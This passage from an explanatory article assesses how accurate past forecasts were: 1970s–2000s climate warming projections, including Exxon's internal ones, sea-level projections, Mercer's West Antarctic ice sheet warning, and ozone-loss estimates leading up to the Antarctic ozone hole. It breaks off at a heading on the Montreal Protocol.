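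A third error was that most of the 1970s projections, as the economist Ross McKitrick (2020) points out, used a climate sensitivity (the eventual warming from a doubling of CO2) of only 2.0 to 2.4°C, which is low by modern standards. In a model without an ocean delay, all of that warming arrives at once. These figures were therefore slightly high for the immediate warming, since the IPCC's likely range for the warming at the time CO2 doubles is 1.4 to 2.2°C.

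John Sawyer of the British Met Office had the best balance of scores among the early forecasters, with 0.83 on both tests. In 1972 he predicted 0.6°C of warming between 1969 and 2000, and the measured warming was 0.51 to 0.56°C. RealClimate's *How good have climate models been at truly predicting the future?* (2019) calls this success "somewhat fortuitous".

A projection that is accurate partly by luck may not stay accurate. Wallace Broecker's 1975 paper forecast 373 ppm of CO2 for 2000, only 3 ppm too high, and its projected temperatures stayed fairly close to the measurements for a few decades. By 2016, its CO2 figure was 20 ppm too high and its projected warming was well above the actual warming.

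The scores for the full set show that judging projections by temperature alone can be misleading. On the first test, which does this, the seven projections from the 1970s average 0.72 and the ten from 1981 to 2001 average 0.69, which suggests no improvement. On the second test, the averages are 0.62 and 0.75. The later models had better physics, including the ocean's delaying effect on warming, but no longer benefited from errors that cancelled out. The early modellers still had the right mechanism, since they left out parts of the climate system but did not invent any.

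### The projection that failed and the expected cooling

S. I. Rasool and Stephen Schneider's 1971 projection did worst on the first test. Its skill was 0.19, meaning it predicted only about a fifth of the warming that occurred. They estimated climate sensitivity at 0.8°C, which gives a magnitude ratio of 0.27 against the modern best estimate of 3°C.

RealClimate traces this mainly to two omissions by Rasool and Schneider. They left out the cooling that added CO2 causes within a few months in the stratosphere, the layer above the weather. A colder stratosphere sends less heat to space, so the planet retains more. In Hansen's 1981 model, doubling CO2 cut the outgoing heat by 2.4 watts per square metre at first, and by a total of 3.8 once the stratosphere had cooled. Rasool and Schneider also ignored the sunlight that water vapour absorbs, which increases as warmer air takes up more vapour.

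The low figure mattered because Rasool and Schneider compared CO2 with aerosols in the same paper, and calculated that a fourfold increase in aerosols could cool the Earth enough to start an ice age. Aerosols do cool the Earth, but they seemed likely to overwhelm the effect of CO2 because Rasool and Schneider had estimated that effect at about a quarter of its proper size.

In 1975 Schneider pointed out the mistakes in a paper he had co-written. In 1981 he repeated the calculation with S. L. Thompson, and the new projection scored 0.76 and 0.82. Replacing the failed forecast with a good one took ten years, and the correction came from better physics, before the warming had become obvious.

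Only a minority of scientists in the 1970s expected the world to cool, though they could cite measurements showing that the Northern Hemisphere had cooled by about half a degree between 1940 and 1970. In a 2008 survey, Peterson and colleagues found that about 14 percent of the peer-reviewed literature from 1965 to 1977 anticipated global cooling. Someone who followed the majority of published papers in the 1970s would have expected warming, even though most specialists in 1910 had dismissed it.

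### Exxon's private projections

The oil company Exxon employed its own climate scientists, although it had an interest in the forecasts being wrong. Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes (2023), in *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections*, collected 32 internal documents and 72 scientific papers by the company's researchers. Twelve of these, dated from 1977 to 2003, contained 16 temperature projections. Company scientists had built or run the models behind 12 of the projections, mostly together with academics, and the other four came from outside research.

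The team applied the same two tests as Hausfather and colleagues, with measurements to 2019. Ten of the 16 projections (63 percent) were consistent with the observed warming over time, and 12 (75 percent) were consistent with the observed warming per unit of forcing. Several projections were high and low versions of the same graph, so the team's results can also be counted by graph or table, in which case 10 of 12 (83 percent) passed the first test. Skill on that test averaged 0.67 for all 16 projections and 0.72 for the company's own models, about the same as the 0.69 for academic and government projections.

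The projections varied widely in quality. A 1985 projection by Martin Hoffert, an academic, and Brian Flannery of Exxon scored 0.99. The earliest, which an Exxon scientist took from outside research in 1977, scored −0.22 because it projected more than twice the actual warming.

Exxon's scientists also estimated when human-caused warming would become detectable. The median of their 11 estimates from 1979 to 1985 was the year 2000, give or take five years. The IPCC announced in 1995 that it had detected a human influence on global temperature, so the median was off by about five years at most.

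Two of the paper's authors have given expert input to some of the lawsuits against Exxon, but their scoring method came from earlier work on other models. The results show that people with a financial interest in a different answer reached the same one as other scientists. They don't independently confirm the science, because Exxon's researchers used the same physics and worked with some of the same academics. The company disputed the science in public. As late as 1999 its chief executive, Lee Raymond, said climate projections rested on "completely unproven climate models, or, more often, sheer speculation".

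### Temperatures to 2025 and the recent speed-up

Since 2017 the measurements have moved towards Hansen's middle scenario. RealClimate's *Model-Observation Comparisons*, updated in January 2026, gives the trends from 1984 to 2025. Schmidt's 2018 article gives them up to 2017, using the same temperature record.

| Warming per decade since 1984 | To 2017 | To 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Measured | 0.19°C | 0.23°C |
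| Scenario A | 0.33°C | 0.35°C |
| Scenario B | 0.28°C | 0.29°C |
| Scenario C | 0.16°C | 0.15°C |

The magnitude ratio for Scenario B fell from 1.47 to 1.26 in eight years. Scenario C, which Michaels and Maue had judged the most accurate, now gives about two-thirds of the measured warming. If Hansen actually expected warming halfway between A and B, as the 1987 testimony suggests, the ratio is about 1.4.

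The overshoot may have shrunk partly because the real forcing moved closer to what Scenario B assumed, as many countries cleaned up their air and reflective aerosols declined. The smaller overshoot therefore does not prove that the model's high sensitivity was right. The old forcing error of 1.27 covers a different period from the new ratio of 1.26, so dividing the ratio by it would not be a valid correction, even though the result would be almost perfect.

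Scientists disagree about how much warming has accelerated and why. An opinion article in Pearls and Irritations, *Avoiding 'worse-case' climate warming is big news. But is it true?*, says that warming has accelerated by half over the last two decades because aerosol emissions have fallen, and that the result is far beyond the IPCC's projections. It also cites Hansen, whose estimate of climate sensitivity is now above the IPCC's upper range. RealClimate's comparison does not support the claim about the projections, because the long-term trends in the models from about 2011 still fit measurements up to 2025 well.

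The newest models fit the measurements less well than earlier ones. According to Skeptical Science's *Comparing climate models with observations*, the average of the models behind the IPCC's 2021 report warms about 25 percent faster than the world has over the past 55 years. Some of these models have a climate sensitivity above 5°C, which raises the average. The IPCC therefore made its own assessment of future warming instead of relying on the plain average as it had in earlier reports.

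The overshoot is evidence against a very high climate sensitivity but does not rule it out, because strong aerosol cooling could have offset part of the warming. This will be easier to judge as the air gets cleaner. A decline in aerosols can add only as much warming as they had been offsetting, whereas a higher sensitivity would raise every projection for the rest of the century.

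## Sea level and the West Antarctic ice sheet: a good total from wrong parts

A warmer climate raises sea level because water expands as it warms and because ice on land melts or slides into the ocean. This ice comes from mountain glaciers and the ice sheets of Greenland and Antarctica. People add a smaller amount by pumping groundwater, much of which ends up in the sea. Floating ice adds almost nothing when it melts because it already displaces its own weight of water.

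The sea rose by an average of 1.85 mm a year from 1901 to 2025, and by 3.40 mm a year after satellite measurements began in 1993, according to *Sea Level Emulator Intercomparison Project (SLEIP) Phase 1* (Nauels, Möller and colleagues, 2026). A sea-level forecast starts from a temperature forecast, so it can go wrong in all the same ways, and also in how it treats the ice.

### The IPCC's 1996 projection

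The IPCC published its second report in 1996, soon after the satellite record began. In 2025 Torbjörn Törnqvist and Sönke Dangendorf compared the report's sea-level projection with 30 years of measurements. The most likely projected rise was almost 8 cm, and the sea rose 9 cm, according to Tulane University's *Study finds sea-level projections from the 1990s were spot on*. The magnitude ratio is just under 0.9, which is better than for most of the temperature projections.

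Wrong guesses about emissions hardly affect this score. Warrick, Le Provost and colleagues explained in the *IPCC Second Scientific Assessment* that the choice of emissions scenario made little difference to projected sea level for the first half of the 21st century, because the oceans and ice were still responding to earlier forcing.

The parts of the projection were less accurate than the total. *Sea levels are rising as predicted* (2025) reports that the IPCC treated the ice sheets' contribution as negligible, assuming that changes in ice flow would not matter for decades. The table divides the measured 9 cm using the Antarctic Environments Portal's shares for 1993 to 2018.

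| Source of the rise | Measured share | Amount in a 9 cm rise | Projection of 1996 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Expansion of warming water | 46% | 4.1 cm | Slightly too high |
| Mountain glaciers | 20% | 1.8 cm | Fairly accurate |
| Greenland and Antarctica | 23% | 2.1 cm | Negligible |
| Groundwater and other water on land | 11% | 1.0 cm | Too low |

Leaving out the ice sheets should have made the projection more than 2 cm too low, but it was only about 1 cm too low. The other parts of the projection must together have been at least 1 cm too high, mainly because the IPCC expected seawater to expand more than it did.

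The IPCC's next report, the *Working Group I* report of 2001, had no such offset. It projected that expansion would add 3.9 to 4.3 cm from 1990 to 2020, and glaciers 1.6 to 1.7 cm. These estimates were better than the previous report's and very close to the measured figures, although the periods differ by a few years. But the total was worse, because they add up to at most 6 cm, a third less than the actual rise. Later assessments that left out changes in ice flow were also unrealistically low, according to *Sea levels are rising as predicted*.

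Törnqvist and Dangendorf wrote that the success of the 1996 projection gives "considerable confidence" in projections of the future. That confidence is reasonable for expansion and glaciers, which made up two-thirds of the rise, but not for the ice sheets, which the projection got wrong. The errors are also unlikely to keep cancelling, because expansion grows smoothly as the ocean takes up heat, while ice loss can speed up on its own. Since about 2005, land ice has added more to sea level than expansion has.

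Agreement among today's sea-level models doesn't prove that they are right either. Nauels and colleagues compared seven simplified models and found that they gave similar results for thermal expansion and glaciers largely because they share formulas and data.

### The higher projections of 1983 and 1990

Earlier forecasts were much higher. In 1983 John Hoffman and colleagues at the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) projected a rise of between 56 and 345 cm by 2100, and thought 144 to 216 cm most likely. They had no model of how ice sheets break up. Hoffman's *Estimates of Future Sea Level Rise* explains that they instead assumed land ice would add either as much as the expansion of warming seawater or twice as much, because estimates for the previous century suggested those ratios. Hoffman conceded that this assumption had "a weak physical basis".

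The crude assumption about ice has so far been one of the better parts of the forecast. From 1993 to 2018, land ice contributed 43 percent of sea level rise and thermal expansion 46 percent, a ratio of 0.93 to 1. But the forecast for expansion looks far too high. Both middle scenarios include 72 cm of it by 2100 (half of the 144 cm total in one and a third of the 216 cm total in the other), while the IPCC's 2001 report projected 22 to 39 cm. Hoffman's climate sensitivity of 3°C matches today's best estimate, so the excess probably came from the assumptions about greenhouse gases. In the middle scenarios, for example, the share of emitted CO2 that stays in the air climbs well above its historical 53 percent.

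Nobody can fully check these projections before 2100, but the sea rose by only about 11 cm from 1993 to 2025. To reach 144 cm, it would have to rise by nearly 18 mm a year for the rest of the century, more than four times the recent rate.

The IPCC's first report, in 1990, gave a lower but still high best estimate of 18 cm by 2030 if emissions went unchecked, according to the National Academies. At 3.40 mm a year, the rise over those forty years would be 13.6 cm, for a magnitude ratio of about 1.3. For 2100 the IPCC gave a range of 30 to 110 cm. The EPA notes that for this range the IPCC assumed extra snowfall over Antarctica would more than offset melting. Antarctica has instead added to the rise, so the IPCC got the direction of its contribution wrong. The estimates fell between 1990 and 1996 mainly because the IPCC had lowered its temperature projections, not because it had found reassuring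 evidence about ice.

In the 1990s, Titus and Narayanan's *The Risk of Sea Level Rise* gave a 65 percent chance that over the next 30 years the sea would rise at least 1 mm a year faster than in the previous century. The earlier rate was about 1.8 mm a year, so the threshold was about 2.8 mm a year, and the actual rate was well above that.

Central estimates of sea level rise by 2100 have stayed fairly steady since the 1980s, but worst-case estimates have changed. *Evolution of 21st Century Sea Level Rise Projections* (2018), which covers more than 70 studies, found that upper projections were 1.3 to 1.8 m in the 1980s, 0.6 to 0.9 m in 2007, and 0.5 to 2.5 m after 2013. Most of the disagreement is about West Antarctica.

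### How a marine ice sheet can collapse

In January 1978 John Mercer, a glaciologist at Ohio State University, published *West Antarctic ice sheet and CO2 greenhouse effect* in *Nature*. He warned that a rapid 5 m rise in sea level might be "imminent or in progress" once CO2 in the air had doubled. Specialists such as Stephen Schneider thought the Antarctic ice would take millennia to respond. Mercer agreed about East Antarctica, where most of the ice rests on land above sea level. West Antarctica is different because much of its ice sits in a basin up to 2,500 m below sea level.

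The process, which glaciologists now call marine ice sheet instability, works like this:

1. Near the coast the ice becomes thin enough to float. The place where it lifts off the bed is the grounding line, and the floating part beyond it is an ice shelf.
2. The shelf rubs against the sides of its bay and against shallow parts of the seabed. This friction holds back the ice behind it.
3. Warm water or warm air thins the shelf or breaks it up. The ice behind it then flows faster and gets thinner.
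4. The thinned ice floats off the bed, so the grounding line moves inland. Because the bed slopes down in that direction, the ice at the new grounding line is thicker.
5. Thicker ice flows out faster. The glacier loses more than snowfall replaces, thins again, and the grounding line retreats further.

Glaciologists argued for decades about the fourth and fifth steps because they could not calculate the forces at the grounding line. Christian Schoof solved that problem in 2007. He found that if no ice shelf holds the ice back, the flow across the line grows with roughly the 4.75th power of the ice's thickness there. Ice that is 10 percent thicker therefore discharges about 57 percent more. By the same rule, retreat slows and stops on a bed that rises inland.

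*West Antarctic ice sheet and CO2 greenhouse effect* (Benn and Sugden, 2020), a review with the same title as Mercer's paper, defines collapse as retreat that continues even if the original warming stops. Collapse in this sense can be fast or slow. An ice shelf can collapse in days, while a large ice sheet may take hundreds of years or a thousand.

### Scoring Mercer's claims

Mercer also named a warning sign. Ice shelves on the Antarctic Peninsula, the arm of land that points towards South America, would break up first, starting with the northernmost. The prediction came true. The Independent reported that five had broken up by 1996 as the local climate warmed by 2.5°C in 50 years. The Larsen B shelf followed in 2002, 24 years after the warning. Mercer's paper, reprinted in *The 1978 Paper That Predicted Our Approaching Climate Disaster* (von Hassett, 2017), lists four shelves to watch.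 Larsen B is not among them, though it fits the general rule. Mercer also already had some evidence, since satellite images showed that about a quarter of one of the four, the Wordie Ice Shelf, had broken away between 1966 and 1974.

Mercer's main claim was that the ice behind the shelves could retreat irreversibly. Benn and Sugden report wide agreement that such a retreat has begun around the Amundsen Sea, where the Thwaites and Pine Island glaciers reach the coast. Researchers reached that conclusion in two 2014 papers, 36 years after Mercer's paper.

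Mercer was mostly wrong about the trigger. He noticed that ice shelves exist only where the air stays below freezing in midsummer, and calculated that about 5°C of warming would bring the two largest shelves, the Ross and the Filchner-Ronne, to that limit. The best climate model of the time projected more than 10°C of warming at that latitude if CO2 doubled. The rule worked on the Peninsula, but the rest of Antarctica is still too cold for surface melting to explain the losses. Around the Amundsen Sea, the shelves are melting from below because human-caused climate change has shifted the winds, which brings warm ocean water to them. Mercer knew that warm water could melt shelves from below, but he based his threshold on air temperature.

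Mercer's date depended on emissions. He expected CO2 to double in about 50 years if fuel use kept accelerating, and in about 200 if it stayed constant. Englander, in *Mercer’s Famous Sea Level Forecast*, expects about 440 ppm in 2028, far short of 560 ppm, which is double the pre-industrial level. If CO2 keeps rising by about 2.5 ppm a year, it will double around 2078. Mercer's faster date would then be too early, with a timing error of −50 years, though the actual doubling time would lie between his two cases.

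Mercer's estimate of a 5 m rise in sea level also looks too high. His best evidence came from the last warm period between ice ages, about 120,000 years ago, when he believed the West Antarctic ice sheet had disappeared. *Already Too Warm for the Ice Sheets* (2025) puts global temperature then at only 0.5 to 1.5°C above the pre-industrial level, and sea level at probably several metres above today's. Octopuses on opposite sides of West Antarctica are so closely related that open water probably once connected them. But ice on the region's mountains survived, and Benn and Sugden cite models in which the ice loss raised sea level by about 3 m. Mercer's magnitude ratio is therefore 1.7 (5 m divided by 3 m).

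CO2 has not yet doubled, so we don't know whether a doubling would lead to disaster. The retreat began before any doubling, so Mercer was, if anything, too cautious on this point.

### Why the present rate is a poor guide

West Antarctica loses about 160 gigatonnes more ice each year than it gains, according to Benn and Sugden. Covering the ocean's 360 million square kilometres with a millimetre of water takes about 360 gigatonnes, so

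160 ÷ 360 = 0.44 mm of sea-level rise a year.

The figure for Antarctica as a whole is lower, estimated at around a third of a millimetre a year (*PROTECT*, 2025), because extra snow has thickened the ice elsewhere. At 0.44 mm a year, a rise of 3 m would take nearly 7,000 years.

That calculation assumes a constant rate, but the theory predicts acceleration. The flow of ice into the Amundsen Sea grew by 77 percent between 1973 and 2013. Suppose snowfall and outflow were both 100 units at the start, and snowfall stayed constant. By 2013 the outflow would be 177 and the net loss 77. Another rise of 77 percent would bring the outflow to 313 and the net loss to 213, nearly three times as much. The growth may not continue, since a ridge in the bed could halt the retreat for a long time.

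Ice-sheet models also disagree about how fast West Antarctica would collapse, with some showing it taking centuries to millennia and others decades to centuries. They differ mainly in how they treat the ice cliffs that remain when a shelf is gone. Above a certain height, a cliff can't support its own weight. In 2015 David Pollard and colleagues proposed that such a cliff would fall and expose a taller one behind it, which would fall in turn, continuing inland. With this process in their model, Robert DeConto and Pollard projected in 2016 that Antarctica could add tens of centimetres to sea level by 2100 and several metres in the centuries after.

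No cliffs tall enough exist today, so nobody has seen whether they would behave like this. Sceptics argue that ice that loses its shelf gradually has time to flow and thin instead of snapping. In 2024 Mathieu Morlighem and colleagues simulated the sudden loss of the shelf in front of Thwaites and found no runaway cliff collapse there this century.

The newest work has found a different reason for concern. UC Irvine (2026) describes a model in which warm, pressurised seawater reaches a larger area underneath Thwaites. In the model, the glacier adds up to 30 mm to sea level by 2100 even without further warming, twice the earlier estimates, though only some of the simulations were that high (NASA, 2026). A rise of 30 mm is far short of metres, but it works out to about 0.4 mm a year from a single glacier, nearly as much as all of West Antarctica adds now.

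Others do not rule out a much larger rise. The WMO (2025), the UN's weather agency, says a rise of 2 m by 2100 remains possible with high emissions if West Antarctica loses ice rapidly and irreversibly. ICCI's *Without Emissions Cuts, A Real Risk of Extreme Sea-level Rise by 2100* (2026), a campaign group's summary of a journal paper, says governments may need to plan for at least 1 m this century. For 2300, the models that Nauels and colleagues compared project a rise of 1 to 11 m in a scenario close to current climate policies, and Antarctica is the largest source of the uncertainty.

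### How scientists received the warning

Many of Mercer's colleagues dismissed the paper. According to Cashen's *John H. Mercer*, they called him an alarmist, journals rejected his research, and he failed to get funding. Glaciologists said the work read like a "grade B movie". That criticism was about how the conclusion sounded and gave no reason to doubt any step of the argument. Mercer, who died in 1987, had stated his assumptions, called the climate models crude, and written that better ones might make the outlook less alarming.

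His admirers have since made the opposite mistake. Cashen calls his prediction of melting ice and rising seas "spot on", and von Hassett credits him with "incredible accuracy" because ice shelves on the Peninsula had collapsed. David Vaughan and Chris Doake of the British Antarctic Survey were more careful in 1996, confirming the loss of the shelves but disagreeing that it would raise sea level significantly. Although the loss was good evidence for Mercer's mechanism, it did little to support his word "rapid", because slow and fast collapses would begin the same way.

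The IPCC's caution also led to an error. Warrick and colleagues wrote in 1996 that scientists knew too little to quantify the risk from West Antarctica, and that a major sea-level rise from its collapse by 2100 was unlikely. They may well turn out to be right about the collapse. But because they could not calculate changes in ice flow, their central projection included almost nothing for them, which amounted to a forecast that these changes would barely raise sea level. That forecast was 2 cm too low within 30 years, even without a collapse.

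Titus and Narayanan recognized at the time that a forecaster who has only a low, a medium and a high scenario must either include the collapse in the high one, knowing that some people will overreact, or omit it and fail to warn anyone. They thought that the reports of the 1980s had probably overstated the risk and that the IPCC's had perhaps left it out entirely. They instead asked twenty researchers for probabilities, including some who expected a collapse and some who expected hardly any warming, and gave each the same weight. This produced a median estimate of a 45 cm rise by 2100 and a 1 percent chance of more than 112 cm. The IPCC now plots the improbable outcomes separately in its figure *Global mean sea level rise relative to 1900*, which shows the likely ranges as shaded bands, with a dashed curve above them for ice-sheet processes that are improbable but that scientists cannot rule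 out.

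## Ozone loss: the right chemical culprit and an unforeseen hole

The chemists who projected ozone loss in the 1970s and early 1980s did not know about the process that would do the most damage, whereas the IPCC's scientists knew they were leaving changes in ice flow out of their 1996 sea-level projection.

Ozone is a form of oxygen with three atoms per molecule (O3) instead of two. Most of it is in the stratosphere, about 10 to 50 km up, where ultraviolet light creates it from ordinary oxygen. It makes up only about three parts per million of the air there, but it absorbs ultraviolet wavelengths that no other gas in the atmosphere blocks. This light damages DNA, and *The Antarctic ozone hole* (Douglass, Newman and Solomon, 2014) lists skin cancer and cataracts among the results. Scientists measure the ozone overhead in Dobson units, and 100 units equal a layer of pure ozone 1 mm thick at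 standard temperature and pressure.

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are compounds of carbon, chlorine and fluorine. Industry began using them in the 1920s to replace toxic and flammable refrigerants such as ammonia, and later used them in spray cans, foams and solvents. They hardly react with anything, so they are safe to handle, but nothing in the lower atmosphere removes them. In 1971 James Lovelock and colleagues found that the air contained nearly as much of the two main CFCs as factories had ever produced.

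### The chlorine cycle

In June 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, explained where these gases would end up. Their mechanism has four steps:

1. Air slowly carries the CFCs up into the stratosphere. Up to about 24 km, the ozone above protects them from the ultraviolet light that could break them apart.
2. Higher up, that light splits off chlorine atoms.
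3. A chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from ozone: Cl + O3 → ClO + O2.
4. The chlorine monoxide (ClO) meets a free oxygen atom and gives up its own: ClO + O → Cl + O2.

The last two steps add up to O3 + O → 2 O2. They leave the chlorine unchanged and able to repeat them, so a small amount can destroy a great deal of ozone. The chlorine stops only when it is bound in hydrogen chloride or chlorine nitrate, called reservoir gases, which do not react with ozone.

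Only about 1 percent of the atmosphere's mass rises high enough each year for its CFCs to break down significantly. The two main CFCs therefore last 52 and 102 years on average, so the damage would continue long after a ban. Later measurements confirmed every step of this mechanism, but it was difficult to calculate how much ozone would disappear.

### Four official estimates in eight years

Accounts conflict on how much ozone loss Molina and Rowland first predicted. The Los Angeles Times' *Studies Renew Anxiety About Fading Ozone*, published 12 years after their warning, gives 20 to 30 percent, but it later describes 4.9 to 9.4 percent as only a little lower than their first predictions. The US National Academy of Sciences' estimates are a clearer record. *New assessments of ozone depletion* (Jacobs, 1980) gives the first two.

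The table shows them alongside calculations by the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, which Johnston, Kaufman and colleagues collected in *Model Predictions of Ozone Changes*.

| Year of the Academy's report | Academy's estimate of eventual global loss | Livermore's calculation, same emissions each time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1976 | 7.5% | 14% (1975), 7% (1977) |
| 1979 | 16.5% | 19% (1979) |
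| 1982 | 5–9% | 5% (1981) |
| 1984 | 2–4% | 4% (1984) |

The Livermore group repeated its calculation about once a year with the latest chemistry, but always assumed that CFC emissions would stay at their 1974 rate. Because the assumed emissions never changed, all the swings in the last column came from changes in the science.

Most of them came from new laboratory measurements of how fast hydrogen compounds react. The most important of these compounds, hydroxyl (OH), frees chlorine from hydrogen chloride, which speeds up ozone loss. It also turns nitrogen dioxide, which destroys ozone too, into harmless nitric acid. So when a new measurement raised the calculated amount of hydroxyl, the calculated ozone loss from chlorine rose and the loss from nitrogen oxides fell. Livermore also calculated how nitrogen oxides from a hypothetical fleet of high-flying aircraft would affect ozone. The result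 went from a 10 percent loss in 1974 to a 4 percent gain in 1978 and back to a 7 percent loss in 1981.

The total was sensitive to such revisions because it was a small difference between two large effects. At an altitude of 40 km, where the chlorine cycle is most effective, four models predicted that constant emissions would eventually destroy 62 to 64 percent of the ozone. But ozone lower down would increase. The Los Angeles Times reported one scenario in which a 30 percent loss in the upper stratosphere and a 10 percent gain below, where there is more ozone, produced a total loss of only 2 percent.

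In the early 1980s modellers also began to include other gases. Carbon dioxide cools the stratosphere, which slows the reactions that destroy ozone, and methane interferes with the chlorine chemistry. Johnston and colleagues compared several models for a future stratosphere with 8 parts per billion (ppb) of chlorine. Chlorine alone reduced ozone by 3 to 9 percent. When the models also included twice as much carbon dioxide and methane and 20 percent more nitrous oxide, the results ranged from a 5.2 percent loss to a 0.2 percent gain.

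Few of these calculations allowed for growth in CFC production. Donald Wuebbles, who ran Livermore's model, called it "silly" to hold emissions at the 1980 rate, because production had grown by about 10 percent in each of the previous three years. Arrhenius and Callendar had made the same mistake about coal. In April 1985, the US Environmental Protection Agency produced the first report to include growth. It projected a 26 percent ozone loss by 2075 if production grew by 2.5 percent a year, and as much as 60 percent by the middle of the century if it grew by 4.5 percent. Many scientists thought these figures were too high.

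### Why the threat became a "non-issue"

The United States acted while the estimates were still high, banning CFCs in most spray cans in 1978. Canada and a few Nordic countries did the same. Cosmetic and household sprays made up about 58 percent of CFC sales in 1976, so a worldwide ban would have cut emissions substantially. But most countries did not follow, and growth in other uses soon offset the reductions.

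By 1984, the estimate of ozone loss had fallen to 2 to 4 percent at some time in the next century, and the pressure to do more had gone. Rowland said that the industry "jumped all over those low numbers" to justify continued production. Wuebbles thought the numbers had given the public and the media "a false sense of security". At a conference in Vienna in March 1985, the United States wanted other countries to ban CFC sprays at once. The convention the countries agreed on committed them only to do more research, disclose their production, and meet again in 1987.

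The best estimate had fallen, as the industry said, but the 1984 figure was hard to rely on because each of the Academy's last three reports had changed the previous estimate by a factor of more than two. In 1985 the Livermore group ran its model about a hundred times, varying the reaction rates at random within their known uncertainties. For a scenario with a central estimate of 7.7 percent ozone loss, the range within one standard deviation was 1.9 to 13.5 percent.

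Nearly all the models implied that ozone would have fallen by only about half a percent by 1986. That was too little to detect against natural fluctuations, so the lack of visible damage was not reassuring.

Random variation of this kind tests only the reactions already in the model. Johnston and colleagues mention a second kind of uncertainty, for which they could not give a range, from reactions that are missing for lack of data or because "no one has thought of them yet".

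### The hole over Antarctica

In May 1985 Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported that October ozone above their Halley research station had fallen by about 30 percent. Satellite data soon confirmed the loss across the continent and showed that the mid-October minimum had fallen by 40 percent between 1975 and 1984. Shanklin had plotted some of Halley's measurements for an open day in 1983, hoping to reassure visitors that the ozone layer had not changed.

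Farman's team blamed CFCs, but two other explanations were still credible. Winds might have lifted ozone-poor air from below, or the solar cycle might have been responsible. In 1986 Susan Solomon and colleagues, including Rowland and Wuebbles, proposed that chemical reactions on cloud particles were the missing step. NASA flew research aircraft into the region in 1987 and found definitive evidence that chlorine was the cause. The process works like this:

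1. In the dark Antarctic winter, a ring of strong winds called the polar vortex cuts off the air over the continent, which cools below −80°C. At that temperature, thin clouds form even in the very dry stratosphere.
2. On the cloud particles, the two reservoir gases react with each other and release chlorine gas: HCl + ClONO2 → Cl2 + HNO3.
3. The nitric acid (HNO3) stays in the particles, and the larger ones fall out of the stratosphere. This removes the nitrogen that would otherwise lock the chlorine up again.
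4. When the sun returns in spring, even weak visible light splits the chlorine gas into atoms, which attack ozone as in the 1974 cycle: Cl + O3 → ClO + O2.
5. The low sun provides almost none of the free oxygen atoms that the 1974 cycle needs to recover its chlorine. Instead, two ClO molecules join to form Cl2O2, which light breaks up into chlorine atoms and oxygen.

From late August, this cycle and a related one involving bromine destroy 1 to 2 percent of the ozone per day. By early October, almost no ozone is left between 16 and 20 km.

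The hole's location was a surprise because most CFC emissions come from the Northern Hemisphere, and chemists had expected ozone loss at around 40 km, far above the layer that disappeared. Its season was also unexpected, because the known ozone-destroying cycle needs strong sunlight and the hole opens just after the polar night. Explorers had described polar stratospheric clouds around 1900, but nobody had thought they mattered to the chemistry.

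Some of the newer models did show larger losses towards the poles. The sensitivities that Johnston and colleagues list for one such model imply a loss of 11 to 15 percent near the South Pole, depending on the season. That was for 8.2 ppb of chlorine, more than twice as much as the stratosphere has ever held, yet the real loss was at least twice as large.

According to Willi, Ravishankara and colleagues (2021), in *The Precautionary Principle and the Environment*, scientists did not expect noticeable depletion until the middle of the 21st century. That was about 65 years too late, measured against the 1985 report of the hole. The Academy's 1979 forecast was closer, with half of its projected 16.5 percent loss due within 30 years.

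Two pairs of Livermore's random runs faintly hinted at what was missing. They produced extremely large ozone losses, and the team excluded them so that they would not distort the average. They also had far less reactive nitrogen than measurements showed, and such a shortage is one of the conditions that polar clouds create. These runs could not have predicted the hole, because they simulated average air with more than four times the chlorine the stratosphere has ever held. But they showed that the chemistry could produce much larger losses than the central estimate.

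### NASA's supposedly discarded data

In *What did NASA know? and when did they know it?*, Gavin Schmidt (2017) corrects a popular story about the discovery that he admits he had repeatedly told himself. In that story, NASA's satellite had recorded the hole for years, but the software threw out the low readings as errors, and NASA found them only after the British paper appeared.

The software did flag any value below 180 Dobson units as unreliable. Nobody had measured a value below 200 before 1983, so the instrument's calibration did not reach that low. But the flagged values stayed in the files. When NASA's staff began processing the October 1983 data in August 1984, they saw a large increase in flagged readings and looked for ground measurements to compare. The only Antarctic station with publicly available current data was at the South Pole, and it reported a normal 300 units. Its operators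 announced in 1986 that those readings were invalid, because someone had read the wrong channels on the station's instrument.

By December 1984 the NASA team was confident enough in the low values to submit a summary for a conference in Prague the following August. Farman's paper came out three months before the conference.

Farman was less forgiving. In an oral history quoted in a reader's comment below the article, he said that the software was flagging about 70 percent of the October data and that nobody was looking. The Prague submission shows that someone was looking by late 1984. Schmidt blames poor communication between research groups rather than blind trust in software. Japanese scientists had also measured low values at their Syowa station in 1982, but few people noticed when they published the results.

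The corrected story changes the lesson for other early warnings. A second reliable ground station with public data could have confirmed the hole months earlier. A better rule for flagging data would have helped little, because the NASA team found the anomaly anyway. In the early 1980s, the British Antarctic Survey had considered ending the Halley measurements to save money, since nothing seemed to be changing.

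### The global forecast against the measured loss

The Academy estimated global ozone loss, so the Antarctic hole does not settle whether its estimates were right. Willi and colleagues put the highest recorded global loss at about 5 percent, between the 1990s and the early 2000s. The 1979 report implied a loss of about 8 percent by 2009, which gives a magnitude ratio of roughly 1.6. The actual loss already exceeded the 2 to 4 percent that the 1984 report projected for the next century.

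Neither comparison is a clean test, because governments cut CFC production before the forecast period ended. A rough check of the science is to divide the ozone loss by the added chlorine in parts per billion, much as Hausfather and colleagues divided warming by forcing.

Douglass and colleagues report that stratospheric chlorine peaked at about 3.5 ppb around 1998, of which about 0.5 ppb was natural. The measured sensitivity is therefore

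5% ÷ 3.0 ppb = 1.7% per ppb.

The 1985 models predicted ozone loss of 0.4 to 1.3 percent per ppb for a rise of about 7 ppb in chlorine alone, so their magnitude ratio is between 0.25 and 0.8. If anything, this ratio is generous, because in most of these models each extra unit of chlorine destroys more ozone than the last, so they would have predicted even less loss per ppb at 3 ppb.

Some of the measured loss, however, had causes other than chlorine. Bromine from fire extinguishers and pesticides also destroys ozone, and volcanic eruptions can reduce it temporarily, as El Chichón in Mexico did in 1982. These effects probably explain part of the gap between predicted and measured loss. Still, the models appear to have underestimated the damage from a given amount of chlorine, even without counting the hole as a separate failure.

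The Academy's 1982 range of 5 to 9 percent looks like the best of the four, since the measured peak loss is at its lower end, but this was partly luck. The Academy assumed that emissions would continue for a century and produce far more chlorine than the stratosphere ever held, which offset its underestimate of how much ozone a given amount of chlorine would destroy.

### The Montreal Protocol and the world it avoided

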